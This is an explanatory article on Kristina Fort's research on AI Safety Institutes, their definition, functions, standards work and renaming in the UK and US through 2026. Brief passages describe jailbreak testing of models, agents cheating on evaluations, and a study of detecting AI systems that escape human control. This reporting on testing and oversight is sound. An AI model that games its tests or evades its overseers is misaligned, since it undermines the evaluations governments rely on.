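# Kristina Fort on AI Safety Institutes and international AI governance

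## Kristina Fort's career and writings

Kristina Fort researches AI governance, the study of how laws, public bodies and international agreements can steer AI development. She is a Research Manager at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank on the law of advanced AI. In 2024 she wrote two papers about AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that a handful of countries had just created to test the most capable AI systems. She wrote one with Renan Araujo and Oliver Guest, on what these institutes are and what they do. She wrote the other, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, alone. It examines how the institutes could help write international safety standards, including standards agreed with China.

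The UK and US governments announced the first two AI safety institutes around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. By August 2024 Fort could also list institutes in Japan, Singapore and Canada, but noted that they had so far done little work on standards. Both papers therefore describe institutes whose role governments were still deciding.

### Career

Fort studied at Sciences Po Paris and earned a master's degree at the London School of Economics. She has worked for the Czech government and for EU institutions, but neither of the short biographies covering this period lists the offices or posts. She also completed several AI governance courses and fellowships. Fellowships in this field usually involve a few months of mentored research, and many people trained in other subjects enter the field through them.

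The standards paper probably came out of one of these fellowships. In it, Fort gives her affiliation as Pivotal Research, which runs one, and thanks Guest for mentoring the project. She has also worked for a fellowship programme, as AI Governance Research Manager at the Cambridge-based ERA Fellowship. According to LawAI's profile *Kristina Fort*, she has also collaborated with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, and with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the institutes exist to test. LawAI does not describe what either collaboration involved.

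At LawAI she works on the research fellowships and the EU programmes. She appears to still hold the post, as LawAI listed her on its team page in late August 2026.

Fort co-wrote the joint report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, but that does not make her an IAPS researcher. Neither LawAI nor the online magazine Tech Policy Press, in its biography *Kristina Fort*, mentions a job there. Guest had already published with IAPS by May 2024, so the mentorship probably led to the joint report.

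### The terms her papers rely on

Fort takes her definition of frontier AI from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which defines it as highly capable foundation models that "could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Foundation models, such as those behind today's chatbots, are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. The word "could" matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after the public has started using it. A government that wants special rules for frontier models must therefore first find out which models they are.

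The main tool for this is the safety evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do in some area of risk or of how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks on an isolated network and count how many it completes. To test safeguards, the evaluator might ask specialists to try to get the model to help with a dangerous pathogen. The results depend heavily on the set-up. A model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed on the twentieth, or with better software tools, so a failed task is fairly weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

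An AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government body with technical staff that runs such tests and studies how to make AI systems safer. Governments have built them differently. As Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, the US placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an existing standards agency, while Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The UK institute has no regulatory powers, whereas the EU AI Office, which does the job of an institute for the EU, can exercise legal powers under the AI Act.

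Because the institutes vary so much, counting them takes some judgement. Fort listed five in August 2024 and put the EU AI Office in a separate category of "AISI-like" institutions. Two months later, Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, counted seven jurisdictions with "some version" of an institute because he included the EU and France. In June 2025 the US institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

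The last of the basic terms, "standard", is the hardest to define. Fort quotes the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "a formula that describes the best way of doing something", and a looser one, "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use". In practice, a standard is an agreed rule or method for doing or measuring something. It might cover how a company manages the risks of an AI system, or how a laboratory tests one. Standards development organisations (SDOs), such as ISO, write and maintain standards.

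Most standards are voluntary, but Fort notes that they can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. In the EU, for example, the AI Act sets out fairly general requirements, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing the technical details. A company that wants to show it has complied with the law then has a strong reason to follow standards that began as voluntary guidance.

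Standards matter to the institutes because of the weakness in evaluations described above. If the British and American institutes test the same model for hacking ability, but one allows a single attempt at each task and the other allows twenty, their scores will differ. Neither government will know whether the other has found something alarming or run a more generous test. An agreed method would remove that doubt. Fort writes that standards could provide "a comparable baseline for evaluations", clearer guidance for industry, and a way to turn regulation into practical steps. Carnegie Endowment similarly said that one key measure of success for the international network of institutes, which governments launched in Seoul in May 2024, would be whether its members' frameworks could work together despite their differences.

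### The two 2024 papers

Araujo, Fort and Guest published their joint report, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, in October 2024. It examines what the early institutes have in common, which functions they perform and what difficulties they face. Iyer covered it for Tech Policy Press later that month, when India had just announced public consultations on an institute of its own.

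Fort's standards paper came out in September, a few weeks before the joint report it builds on. She cites the report as forthcoming, under the broader working title *Understanding AI Safety Institutes*, and takes her definition of an AISI from it. The standards paper is a policy brief of about ten pages. It starts from a gap that Peter Cihon identified in a 2019 study for GovAI, a research organisation. Cihon found that international work on AI standards had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, and doubted that this would be enough to bring about, for example, a culture of responsible deployment. Fort thanks Cihon, Belinda Cleeland and Hadrien Pouget for sharing their observations.

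Fort asks which countries' institutes should work together to fill that gap. She compares three groupings: the mostly US-aligned governments that signed the Seoul Declaration at the May 2024 AI summit, a forum that brings the US and China together, and the much wider membership of the existing international committee on AI standards.

Fort is the only author of the standards paper, so its proposals are hers. She writes "we" throughout, which can mislead readers who come to it from the joint report. The positions in the joint report belong to Araujo, Fort and Guest together, and its author list does not show who contributed which part.

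### Commentary and later work

Tech Policy Press lists Fort as a contributor and describes her as an "independent analyst". This biography is probably old, since it doesn't mention the ERA Fellowship or LawAI.

Fort may also have co-written *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which lists a "K. Fort" among its 29 authors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the paper, and its subject is close to that of her 2024 work. The identification is plausible but unconfirmed, because the author list gives only first initials. Even if she is the "K. Fort" listed, a paper with 29 authors is poor evidence of her own views.

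## What makes a government body an AI Safety Institute

The seven AISIs and similar bodies that existed by October 2024 had too little in common for a useful definition to cover them all. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) instead defines a "first wave" made up of the institutes that the UK, the US and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024, and describes what the three had in common.

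According to Araujo and colleagues, the British process heavily influenced all three institutes. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Japan set up its institute in February 2024.

### Three traits and three exclusions

By this definition, first-wave institutes are governmental, technical and focused on safety. They are not complex bureaucracies, have no regulatory powers, and handle only part of a government's work on AI. The paper gives reasons for each of these points, but some are more convincing than others.

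The authors use "safety" in a fairly narrow sense. They take it from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI summit and which ties safety to frontier models that people might misuse or fail to control. Existing agencies can deal with AI in their own sectors, but the most advanced models belong to no single sector and change so quickly that governments need specialists to keep up. For the same reason, an institute should not run all AI policy. That job is too large for a small body and, in the authors' view, suits a ministry or a group of agencies better.

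Government status matters mainly because it helps an institute get access to models and information. An institute can only test an unreleased model if the developer lets it, and the authors think companies have been more willing to agree because a refusal could bring tougher enforcement later. A government body can also receive sensitive information from other agencies. Variengien and Martinet (2024) argue in *AI Safety Institutes* that some national security tests may be open only to government bodies with the right authorisation. Araujo and colleagues add that a public body is probably harder for companies to capture than one run by industry, although they count closeness to industry among the problems with the institute model.

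The technical trait is mostly about staff. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The UK hired Geoffrey Irving, known for research on using debate to make AI systems safer. Such experts let an institute argue from evidence and, the authors hope, move quickly with little political friction. The authors want institutes to avoid bureaucracy for the same reason. An agency that distributes welfare or allocates budgets needs elaborate procedures to keep its decisions fair and open, but a testing body can do without most of them.

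However, the institutes' nimbleness is weak evidence that they are a distinctive model, because most new public bodies are small. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff. Nobody could yet know how they would work at ten times that size.

### The case for separating testing from regulation

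The exclusion of regulatory powers has the largest consequences of the three. Araujo and colleagues argue that regulators need heavier procedures and get drawn into political fights over an important industry, and that an institute without such powers avoids both. It can also work more easily with companies. A developer presumably has less to fear from showing a worrying result to a body that cannot fine it, so the government may learn of the problem earlier. The institute can then advise the agencies that do regulate.

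Another think tank report, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), raises a similar worry about the EU AI Office, which has to win companies' trust while enforcing the AI Act against them. The office was also slow to recruit. Within about 80 days of starting work, the UK institute had published a progress report with a list of senior hires, and the US institute had appointed Christiano. The EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after more than 100 days. This is at best weak evidence that the office's regulatory role slowed its hiring, because the office also grew out of existing EU structures, which could explain the delay equally well.

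Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that an agency with both jobs might write technically sounder rules, which is part of the case for combining them. A harder problem is that an evaluation body often cannot act when a model does badly in a test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the US and China, found that eleven of the twenty had an evaluation body and that only the EU AI Office could act on its findings. The UK institute can publish a finding but cannot make a company change its model.

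Separating the two jobs therefore makes sense only where another agency can act on the institute's advice. In 2024 the UK and the US both relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, so they barely had such an agency for frontier AI. The authors still thought it "quite likely" that most institutes would do better to stay out of regulation. That seems right for a new institute that needs access to models and has no legal authority, but it is less convincing for a country that already has an AI law to enforce.

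### Three functions with evaluations at the centre

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, and find safety evaluations in all three. Researchers devise the tests. Work on standards turns a test into a method that others can repeat. Cooperation lets institutes and companies share tests and results. For example, Anthropic let the UK institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the US institute received the results.

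Each function also includes work beyond testing. The UK institute studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. It also coordinated an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to help governments agree on the evidence. The US institute drafted guidance on managing misuse, including measures against model theft.

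The authors say evaluations are central because a test can lead to a decision fixed in advance. If a model fails, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release. Officials can use such a result more easily than general research. In 2024, however, this was still mostly an aim, because the first-wave institutes had no power to attach consequences to a failed test.

#### From a research test to a standard

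The UK institute's work on safeguards illustrates how a test might become a standard. The institute began by researching whether users could "jailbreak" leading models, meaning get round their safeguards and obtain harmful answers, and published results in May 2024.

To make its work repeatable, the institute then drew on HarmBench, a public framework for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, and released its own testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Different teams can use these tools to put the same requests to different models and compare the scores.

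A standard also has to settle how many attempts a tester gets, what counts as a harmful answer and how to report the result, and then an SDO such as ISO has to agree on the text. Jailbreak testing had not reached that stage. In its July 2024 plan for international AI standards, NIST listed testing methods among the urgent topics, but warned that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might need further work before anyone could standardise it.

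#### Developing and setting standards

Araujo and colleagues divide work on standards into two stages. Developing a standard means identifying good practice and writing it down as a guideline. Setting one means turning the guideline into a rule that people act on, often an enforceable one.

The UK institute developed methods and left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. Japan's institute did modest work of its own, such as matching the country's AI guidelines for business to NIST's Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The EU goes furthest, because officials presume that a company following its code of practice complies with the AI Act. A company that does not follow the code must prove compliance in a more burdensome way.

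The US institute is harder to classify. The authors list both developing and setting standards among its activities, but they also write that it and NIST were only beginning the process and not really setting standards yet. The evidence fits this second description better.

The distinction is useful because it separates expertise from authority. An institute can give ISO a good test without having any say over whether a law later refers to that test. The authors expected the institutes to contribute mainly speed and expertise, since SDOs must consult widely and often move slowly.

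#### What the institutes had done by 2024

Only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Its tests covered jailbreaks, help with cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and models' ability to carry out sequences of actions on their own. The US institute had detailed plans and had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, but it had not published any evaluations.

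Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development. It planned to use other institutes' research and evaluations through international partnerships. Araujo and colleagues described a pipeline in which tests originate upstream, in the UK and the US, and Japan is downstream. They thought the EU and Canada might end up downstream as well, because both had less money, fewer specialists and weaker access to the leading companies.

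### Testing the definition on harder cases

The authors compared the first wave with four other bodies. The funding figures date from 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Funding | Classification by Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| US | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 | First wave |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | First wave |
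| EU | AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Same period, but distinct |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Potentially similar |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Potentially similar |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | Potentially a new trend |

These amounts are not very comparable. The Centre for Future Generations describes the UK figure as an initial investment, on top of which the government promised to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. CSIS put the UK institute's annual budget at about £50 million. The US institute depended on Congress for new money each year. The EU's €46.5 million came out of existing budgets and had to pay for a regulator as well as for testing. These differences make the British lead in published evaluations much less surprising.

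The EU AI Office doesn't meet the definition because it regulates the EU's whole AI market. Yet it evaluates general-purpose models, has a unit for AI safety and was due to represent the EU in the International Network. The Centre for Future Generations concluded that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute" and suggested that the risk assessment might be better left to a new institution. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) compared the institutes with the office's safety unit alone. That is probably the fairer comparison, since the unit does much the same job as an AISI, but inside a regulator.

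Sources disagree on whether Singapore's centre is governmental. Araujo and colleagues describe it as an existing government body that Singapore repurposed, whereas CSIS counts it as a government-funded research organisation because it belongs to a university. Araujo and colleagues said they had too little information to classify it, although the Centre for Future Generations credited Singapore with already having red-teamed a frontier model.

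There was almost nothing to classify in Canada, where the government had promised money and signed a partnership with the UK but had given no public updates on the institute. The institute was later structured differently from the British one. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research programmes while another does government-directed research.

Araujo and colleagues are least convincing when they set the French centre apart. France's national computer science institute, Inria, and its metrology laboratory, LNE, founded the centre together to develop evaluations, and its activities look closer to the British institute's than Japan's do. Araujo and colleagues separated it because French AI policy gave more weight to innovation, but that reason concerns the government's priorities more than the centre's work. They suggested that the centre might begin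 a second wave.

Ziosi and colleagues named the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese research organisations, among the institutions that may play a similar role to an AISI. Araujo and colleagues were more doubtful, with good reason. They saw little sign of government involvement, the Network had no website in Chinese, and its members might have carried out the listed projects without it.

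### Generalising from three young institutes

When the joint report came out, the oldest of the three institutes was less than a year old. Japan and the US had followed the British lead, so the similarities between the three show that the model had spread but don't show whether it works. The evidence on evaluations is even more limited, because one institute had published tests and the other two had only plans.

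Araujo and colleagues call their account a "simplified snapshot rather than a timeless prescription" and say that they lacked the information to analyse a second wave. That caveat is adequate for their description, but it does not cover the passages where they move to advice, as they do on regulation. Their evidence shows that three new institutes managed without regulatory powers, but not that they did better as a result.

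### Voluntary access and the claim of "teeth"

The authors also credit the institutes with "adding teeth to the requirements" for companies to provide access to their models, but it is unclear which requirements they mean. They cite an October 2023 UK government announcement that leading companies had published their safety policies, which were voluntary. Elsewhere they describe access itself as voluntary, and they mention press reports that some companies had failed to cooperate with the UK institute, though the institute denied this.

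The most charitable reading of the report is that the institutes' power over companies came from the threat of future laws. Iyer read it this way, writing that government status gives the institutes more leverage over unwilling companies. This may well be true, but companies also had reasons to cooperate that seem to have little to do with fear of enforcement. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined a letter asking Congress to authorise the US institute in law. CSIS reported that the signatories presented this as a benefit to American innovation. Some AI developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work.

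Voluntary access also lets the developer decide how much the testers see. Variengien and Martinet point out that a developer might only let an institute send prompts to a finished model and read its answers. A thorough evaluation may require access to the model's internal workings, or to a version from before the final rounds of training. The EU AI Office has a legal right to extensive access, but an institute that relies on voluntary access has to negotiate for it.

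The position in the UK had not changed by 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that the institute still tested the models that companies chose to submit and had no statutory mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also counts the lack of a legislative basis as a weakness, because ministers can change the institute's scope by political decision. On this point, the definition has proved more accurate than the remark about teeth.

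### How other researchers have used the definition

China had no official AISI, so Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, used the definition to identify Chinese institutions that foreign institutes could talk to instead. They looked for organisations that performed at least one of the three functions and were part of the government or closely linked to it. If an organisation mainly did other work, they required more than one sign of activity in that function, such as several publications.

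This search turned up the Shanghai AI Lab, among others. The lab mainly exists to support China's AI industry, so it would fail the "safety-focused" part of the original definition. But it has built safety benchmarks that an AISI could use, and the looser test was sensible for finding partners. Guest co-wrote both reports, so the looser test is not independent support for the definition.

The Centre for Future Generations is not fully independent either. It based its categories of institute roles on a forthcoming IAPS publication, almost certainly the joint report, and Araujo and colleagues then took most of their funding figures from the centre. CSIS is a better check because it reviewed the institutes' public statements and drew up its own list of nine functions. Most members of the International Network intended to perform seven of them. The other two were encouraging innovation and investigating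 breaches of domestic rules, and only the EU had a regulatory role. This supports the claim that these bodies generally do not regulate.

Kore and Dhawan (2025), in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, cite the joint report for three objectives: evaluating systems, doing safety research and exchanging information. That list leaves out standards and matches the one in Variengien and Martinet instead. Kore and Dhawan give the correct functions shortly afterwards, but credit them to Fort alone.

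*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control. It adopts the first-wave definition and notes that, without regulatory powers, an institute could not respond to such a case by ordering a company to pause a deployment or punishing it for refusing. Bollinger and colleagues still want the institutes to connect outside monitors with the companies, because the institutes already have working relationships with developers and governments.

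The word "governmental" has been the hardest to keep. Fort's own paper used an earlier wording, "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". Elmgren and Guest went back to "government-backed", and Kore and Dhawan to "state-backed". The looser term suits the later bodies better. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) observes that the UK and the US created new government agencies, while Canada, France and eventually China, with CnAISDA, chose decentralised structures.

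## Criticisms of the institutes and how they changed after 2024

The joint report ends with three criticisms of the first-wave institutes. Critics thought the institutes too specialised, worried that they duplicated existing organisations, and doubted their independence from the companies whose models they tested. Araujo and colleagues answer each criticism, mostly by suggesting what the institutes could do next. By late 2026 the British and American governments had renamed their institutes and changed their remits, which makes it possible to check how those suggestions fared.

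### Narrow specialisation

The focus on safety drew criticism from opposite directions. In May 2024, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that evaluations alone cannot show that a model is safe. Red-teaming and benchmarks can be gamed and reveal little about bias or fairness. Testing a model in isolation also misses how it behaves once a hospital or benefits office has built it into a service. Critics in the US argued that a focus on safety would hold back American companies competing with China. Araujo and colleagues cite the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, on that competition.

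The complaint about competitiveness was a fairly weak criticism of the institutes themselves, because they had no power to impose guardrails and several of the largest AI companies had asked Congress to keep the American one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism was harder to answer. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute could publish its priorities and its reasons for them, as NIST had done in its plan for AI standards. That would show people worried about bias how the institute ranked their concern, but it would not make a laboratory test better at predicting harm in a hospital.

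Both governments later stated their priorities and narrowed them. In February 2025 the UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

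In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI. Carvao (2025) described this as a move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he wanted companies to meet national security standards without being limited by them. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to be industry's main government contact for testing and research.

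The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page still describes it as industry's point of contact, and the list of tasks begins almost exactly as it did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Open Magazine noted in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, so this second renaming probably had nothing to do with the institute's work.

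Dropping "safety" from the name also changed the testing less than many people expected. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers had expected CAISI to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept evaluating models. It has also published research on cheating in tests of AI agents, which is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry about gaming.

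In Britain, the AI Security Institute still studies subjects well beyond security in the usual sense, including how chatbots persuade people. In late November 2026, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning concerns safety in the sense governments agreed at Bletchley in 2023.

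The main loss is in work on bias and fairness. The British government explicitly excluded bias, and NIST now tells its evaluators to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Araujo and colleagues had hoped institutes would show an "intention to address other areas next", but neither government has shown one.

### Overlap with other bodies

The criticism about overlap was partly about representation. Only high-income countries had set up institutes by 2024, whereas most developing countries already had a voice at the UN, and China wanted international cooperation on AI to run mainly through the UN. The institutes also risked duplicating work. ISO and similar bodies already had the expertise and legitimacy to write standards, and each new institute would add less if it ran the same general tests as earlier ones.

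Araujo and colleagues suggest dividing the work by national strengths. Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the semiconductor supply chain, could specialise in governing AI chips. The UK and Canada could concentrate on research, and the EU and Brazil on regulation. Smaller countries could share a regional institute.

They also propose membership tiers for the International Network. Core members would see most of the information and accept limits on what their institutes do, while outer members would see less and have more freedom. Guest and Araujo returned to the Network's design in a later commentary, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written with Sumaya Nur Adan and without Fort.

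The joint report acknowledges problems with this. It is unclear how an institute that only does research and one housed inside a regulator would exchange information about a dangerous model, or how competing countries would share the work smoothly. The authors also argue that some duplication is useful, because a second agency may catch what the first one missed. They cite Fort's own paper for the idea that institutes could add capacity to the standards bodies and speed up their work.

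#### What the summits produced

Any division of labour would have to go through the Network, which came out of the AI summits. Araujo and colleagues saw these meetings as one of the main occasions for announcements about the institutes. This was a fair description of the first two. At Bletchley in November 2023, the UK and the US launched their institutes, seven leading companies published their safety policies, and governments commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chaired. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to create the Network.

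The authors were worried about the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025, because France had played down safety in favour of innovation and "action". They thought this "may be a concerning detour from the summit's original mission". They were mostly right. US Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the US nor the UK signed the closing statement. The summit still had some benefits for the institutes. The final version of Bengio's report was published in time for it, and shortly beforehand France announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI that links several existing public bodies.

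India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, on the theme of "impact". This time the US and the UK both endorsed the declaration. It was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, although it included a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing tools and benchmarks. The commons may be useful to people who test models, but it gave the institutes no new role. The change of direction that Araujo and colleagues feared had become normal for the summits.

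It mattered less than they expected, because news about the institutes no longer depended on the summits. The British government announced its institute's new name at a security conference in Munich, a few days after the Paris summit. The Commerce Department announced the American change, and the Network took its new name after a technical meeting in San Diego.

#### The Network from Seoul to San Diego

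Sources differ on when the Network began. Governments agreed to it in Seoul in May 2024, but the AI Security Institute dates it to November 2024, when the members first met, in San Francisco, with the US as chair. The membership also changed slightly between those dates. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had not signed the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy had, but they are not members, presumably because the EU represents them.

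Kenya is the only developing country in the group, and neither China nor India is a member. The criticism about missing countries is therefore nearly as strong as it was in 2024.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed it in a wider trend. Both explanations could be true. The American, British and French governments can still agree on measurement, which was already central to the institutes' work.

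Published descriptions of the Network show no membership tiers and no division of work by national strengths. Members are instead trying to agree on how to measure advanced AI, which means pooling work more than dividing it. The clearest example of pooling involves only two members, the British and American institutes, which published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one benchmark measured whether a model could turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. However, the two institutes have a separate agreement to share research and testing, so the Network may deserve little credit for the joint test.

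#### Competition inside the US government

The joint report hardly discusses what turned out to be the most serious overlap, between an institute and the security agencies of its own government. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The same agencies decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

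The order left CAISI with only unclassified testing, although the most worrying results are likely to be classified. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the NSA knows more about cybersecurity, but that CAISI had earned the trust of AI companies and could help outside researchers in a way that a secret process cannot. His argument resembles the joint report's defence of duplication.

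### Closeness to industry

Institutes that depend on companies for access may be lenient with them. Critics also feared that voluntary testing would look like enough oversight and so weaken the case for regulation. Araujo and colleagues recommend that the institutes make transparency a priority and leave regulation to other agencies. They acknowledge that companies will want an institute to protect their trade secrets, which is in tension with transparency.

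The institutes' access to companies has grown since then, though all of it is still voluntary. In 2024 the US institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's directives. The British institute has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

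In the US, though, the threat to transparency came from the government rather than the companies. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

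The pause had exceptions. The joint test of Kimi K3 came out six weeks later, and CAISI also completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a week after the Journal's report. Both models are Chinese, so the administration may mainly want to keep findings about American models private, though two cases are weak evidence. That would be the opposite of what Araujo and colleagues recommended, because American companies are the ones that an institute might be tempted to protect.

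Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, gives the fullest account of CAISI's position. It describes an institute with strong technical staff but very little say in decisions. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI appears to have tested the model involved only days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Senior White House officials, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders had far more influence.

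This is a difficult case for the joint report's argument about regulation. Araujo and colleagues wanted institutes to advise the agencies with regulatory powers, but here the government used its powers over a frontier model and largely bypassed its own testers. The task force that Trump announced in the autumn to coordinate AI policy may not help, because none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where the institute sits.

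The British institute has no regulatory powers either, and it has done much better. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in their latest models and credited CAISI with none. Companies choose what to disclose, so this is imperfect evidence of which institute tested better. But the British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and has unusually direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2026 became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's directors wrote publicly to the prime minister in November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security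 Institute*, 2026).

The table sets the changes of name beside the changes in the work. The comparisons of funding and staff come from Transformer.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute since February 2025 | CAISI from June 2025, later CAISSI |
| Stated focus | Serious security risks, not bias | National security risks and support for industry |
| Testing | Continues | Continues |
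| Publication | Continues | Reported pause in June 2026, then reports on Chinese models |
| Funding in 2026 | Almost six times the US level | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than three times the US level | Small, with a change of director in April 2026 |
| Company access | Voluntary | Voluntary, with at least five companies |

The American figure is a smaller increase than it looks. Congress provides $10 million, the same as in 2024, and the other $5 million is this year's half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

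The change of director also fits poorly with the theory that companies would capture the institutes. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in charge of CAISI. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. However, NIST now expects the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task serves the industry's interests as a matter of policy, whatever the institute's testers find. Araujo and colleagues focused on capture by companies and paid little attention to how easily a government could redirect an institute that has no basis in law.

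In July 2026 a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would have written CAISI's current role into law and raised its budget to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, Fort's colleague at LawAI, told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do much the same work "maybe a little bit better". A more ambitious draft would have authorised $100 million and brought CAISI close to being a regulator by putting it in charge of licensing and overseeing the organisations that audit AI models. The joint report leaned towards keeping an institute's work separate from regulation, but described the choice as a trade-off because combining them could also have benefits.

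Britain faces a similar choice. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Those calls suggest that voluntary testing has not ended public demand for regulation, though ministers may still find the testing a convenient reason to delay legislation.

### Did a second wave arrive?

Araujo and colleagues thought that a second wave of institutes might focus on innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety. They expected such institutes to appeal to developing countries, citing India, where people discussed AI mainly in connection with health, education and agriculture. They tentatively suggested that France might start this wave at the Paris summit.

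Several new bodies fit the description. In January 2025, India announced an institute built as a network of universities and research organisations, with an interest in Indian languages and conditions. The full name of China's CnAISDA includes "development" as well as "safety". France is a weaker example than the authors expected, because INESIA mainly works on evaluation and security, much like the British institute.

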